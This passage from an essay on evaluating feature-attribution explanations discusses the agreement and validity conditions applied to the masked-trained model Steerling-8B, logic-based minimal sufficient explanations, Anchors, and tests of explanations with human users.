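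Their proposal also weakens their claim that the statistical association property is necessary for the common purposes of explanation. The developer in their example, who wants to discard unused inputs, needs a method that credits suppressors, because the model predicts worse without them. The property is a sensible requirement for a reader who treats importance as evidence about the target, but not for this developer.

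Sarpong and Commey similarly say that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods rest on different assumptions. But almost any attribution is correct for some question, so a researcher could excuse a bad one by choosing the question afterwards. A purpose can therefore serve as a standard only if the researcher states it before seeing the scores.

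### Agreement and validity

For someone whose purpose is to predict how a language model reacts to changes in its input, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, offer a precise definition. They call an attribution faithful, relative to a stated set of interventions, if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the observed effects of the interventions to within a stated tolerance.
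- Validity: the model's training included the altered states that the interventions produce, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

They built a model, Steerling-8B, to meet these conditions. It was trained to restore words that a random process had replaced with mask tokens, so inputs with masked words resemble its training data. On standard benchmarks it comes within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The score of an input token is how much the model's raw score for its answer falls when a mask replaces that token. This is one-at-a-time omission again, but with a replacement the model has learned to handle.

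The definition addresses two of the main objections to omission tests. Its validity requirement excludes grey patches and mask tokens that the model has never seen, which largely answers Hase and colleagues' objection that models respond arbitrarily to such inputs. Researchers also have to state which removals their claim covers and how large an error they accept, so others can check whether the claim is true.

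Circularity remains if the interventions are single masks, because the attribution scores are then the observed effects, and agreement is perfect whatever the model does. Only other interventions, such as masking several tokens together, can test the scores. Suppose "Paris" appears twice in a passage, and masking either occurrence alone lowers the raw score for the answer by 0.1, while masking both lowers it by 5. Added together, the two attribution scores predict a fall of 0.2. With a tolerance of 1, the attribution is faithful for single masks but not for pairs.

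Training with masks can make redundancy harder to detect, because the model learns to infer masked features from the remaining ones. Masking a feature that has a copy may then have no effect, even if the model ignores the copy when nothing is masked. Conditional filling has the same problem.

The definition also does not answer the objection about suppressors. A model trained with masks still predicts y better with x2 than without it, and scores that correctly predict this loss can meet both conditions, because the definition does not refer to the target. It also gives little help to an auditor whose finished model was trained without masks, beyond a reason not to trust the usual tests.

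Agreement is less trivial for another part of Steerling-8B, a layer that represents topics people can recognise. Madsen and colleagues call these topics concepts. The raw score for an answer is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder, so one can tell how removing a concept's contribution will change the score before removing it. But a concept's label can be misleading even when the number is correct. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender.

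### Guarantees instead of measured effects

Logic-based definitions of explanation use guarantees instead of measured effects. Under these definitions, an explanation of a decision is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. The set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it guarantees the decision.

This definition gives good answers in some cases that are difficult for omission tests. For the faulty model that outputs the sign of x1 + 2·x3, the value of the coin x3 alone guarantees the output, so the coin is the whole explanation. In the bank's program that uses the applicant's own statement only when the tax record is missing, the tax record guarantees the income figure and the statement does not, so the definition picks the tax record, even though blanking it changes nothing when the two figures agree.

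A decision can have several minimal sets. If a bank accepts anyone who meets at least two of three conditions, an applicant who meets all three has three explanations, one for each pair. Minimal sets also still include suppressors such as x2, because x1 alone cannot guarantee the sign of x1 − x2.

The main weakness of this standard is that the guarantee must hold whatever the values of the other features, even for combinations that never occur. Suppose a model predicts the sign of x1 + x2, where the two features are copies. The explanation must include both, because x1 = 1 doesn't guarantee the prediction if x2 could be −1, although the two never differ. Restricting the guarantee to possible inputs would make either copy sufficient, but nobody can specify which inputs are possible for photographs. Without such a restriction, the explanation of an image may include nearly every pixel, since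 unusual values in a small remaining area could change the classification. Checking a guarantee can also be very slow, as even 100 yes-or-no features have about 10³⁰ combinations.

Anchors, a rule-based attribution method, accepts a set of feature values if it preserves the prediction with high probability. Wilming and colleagues set this probability at 95% in their linear benchmark, and Anchors rated the corner with no signal about as important as the corner where signal and distractor overlap. This is wrong about the target, although the classifier's output does depend on both corners.

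### Human judgement

People can mark the right answer in advance or rate an explanation afterwards. Both methods judge the explanation by what people expect, so people may reject a correct explanation because the model uses a real pattern that no expert knows about. Wilming and colleagues also worry that a pathologist may search an importance map for familiar structures and ignore the rest, so that a poor explanation confirms what the pathologist already believed.

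A more objective method is to measure whether explanations help people with a task. Researchers compare people who see the AI's prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction, people working alone and the AI alone. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies that found no correlation between the presence of explanations and how well people and AI performed together. People's trust in the AI's decisions also did not match how well it performed.

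The main weakness of this standard is that an explanation can meet it by being persuasive, even if it is incorrect. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and doctors alone are right in 80. An explanation that persuades the doctors to accept every recommendation raises their accuracy to 90%, even if it highlights random pixels. The cases the AI gets wrong are a better test, because a useful explanation should help the doctors reject those recommendations without rejecting the correct ones.

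Questions of meaning are harder to settle without human judgement. Only people can decide whether "sports" is an adequate label for one of Steerling-8B's concepts, or whether a regulator who asks about "influence" means the first row of the hiring table or the second.
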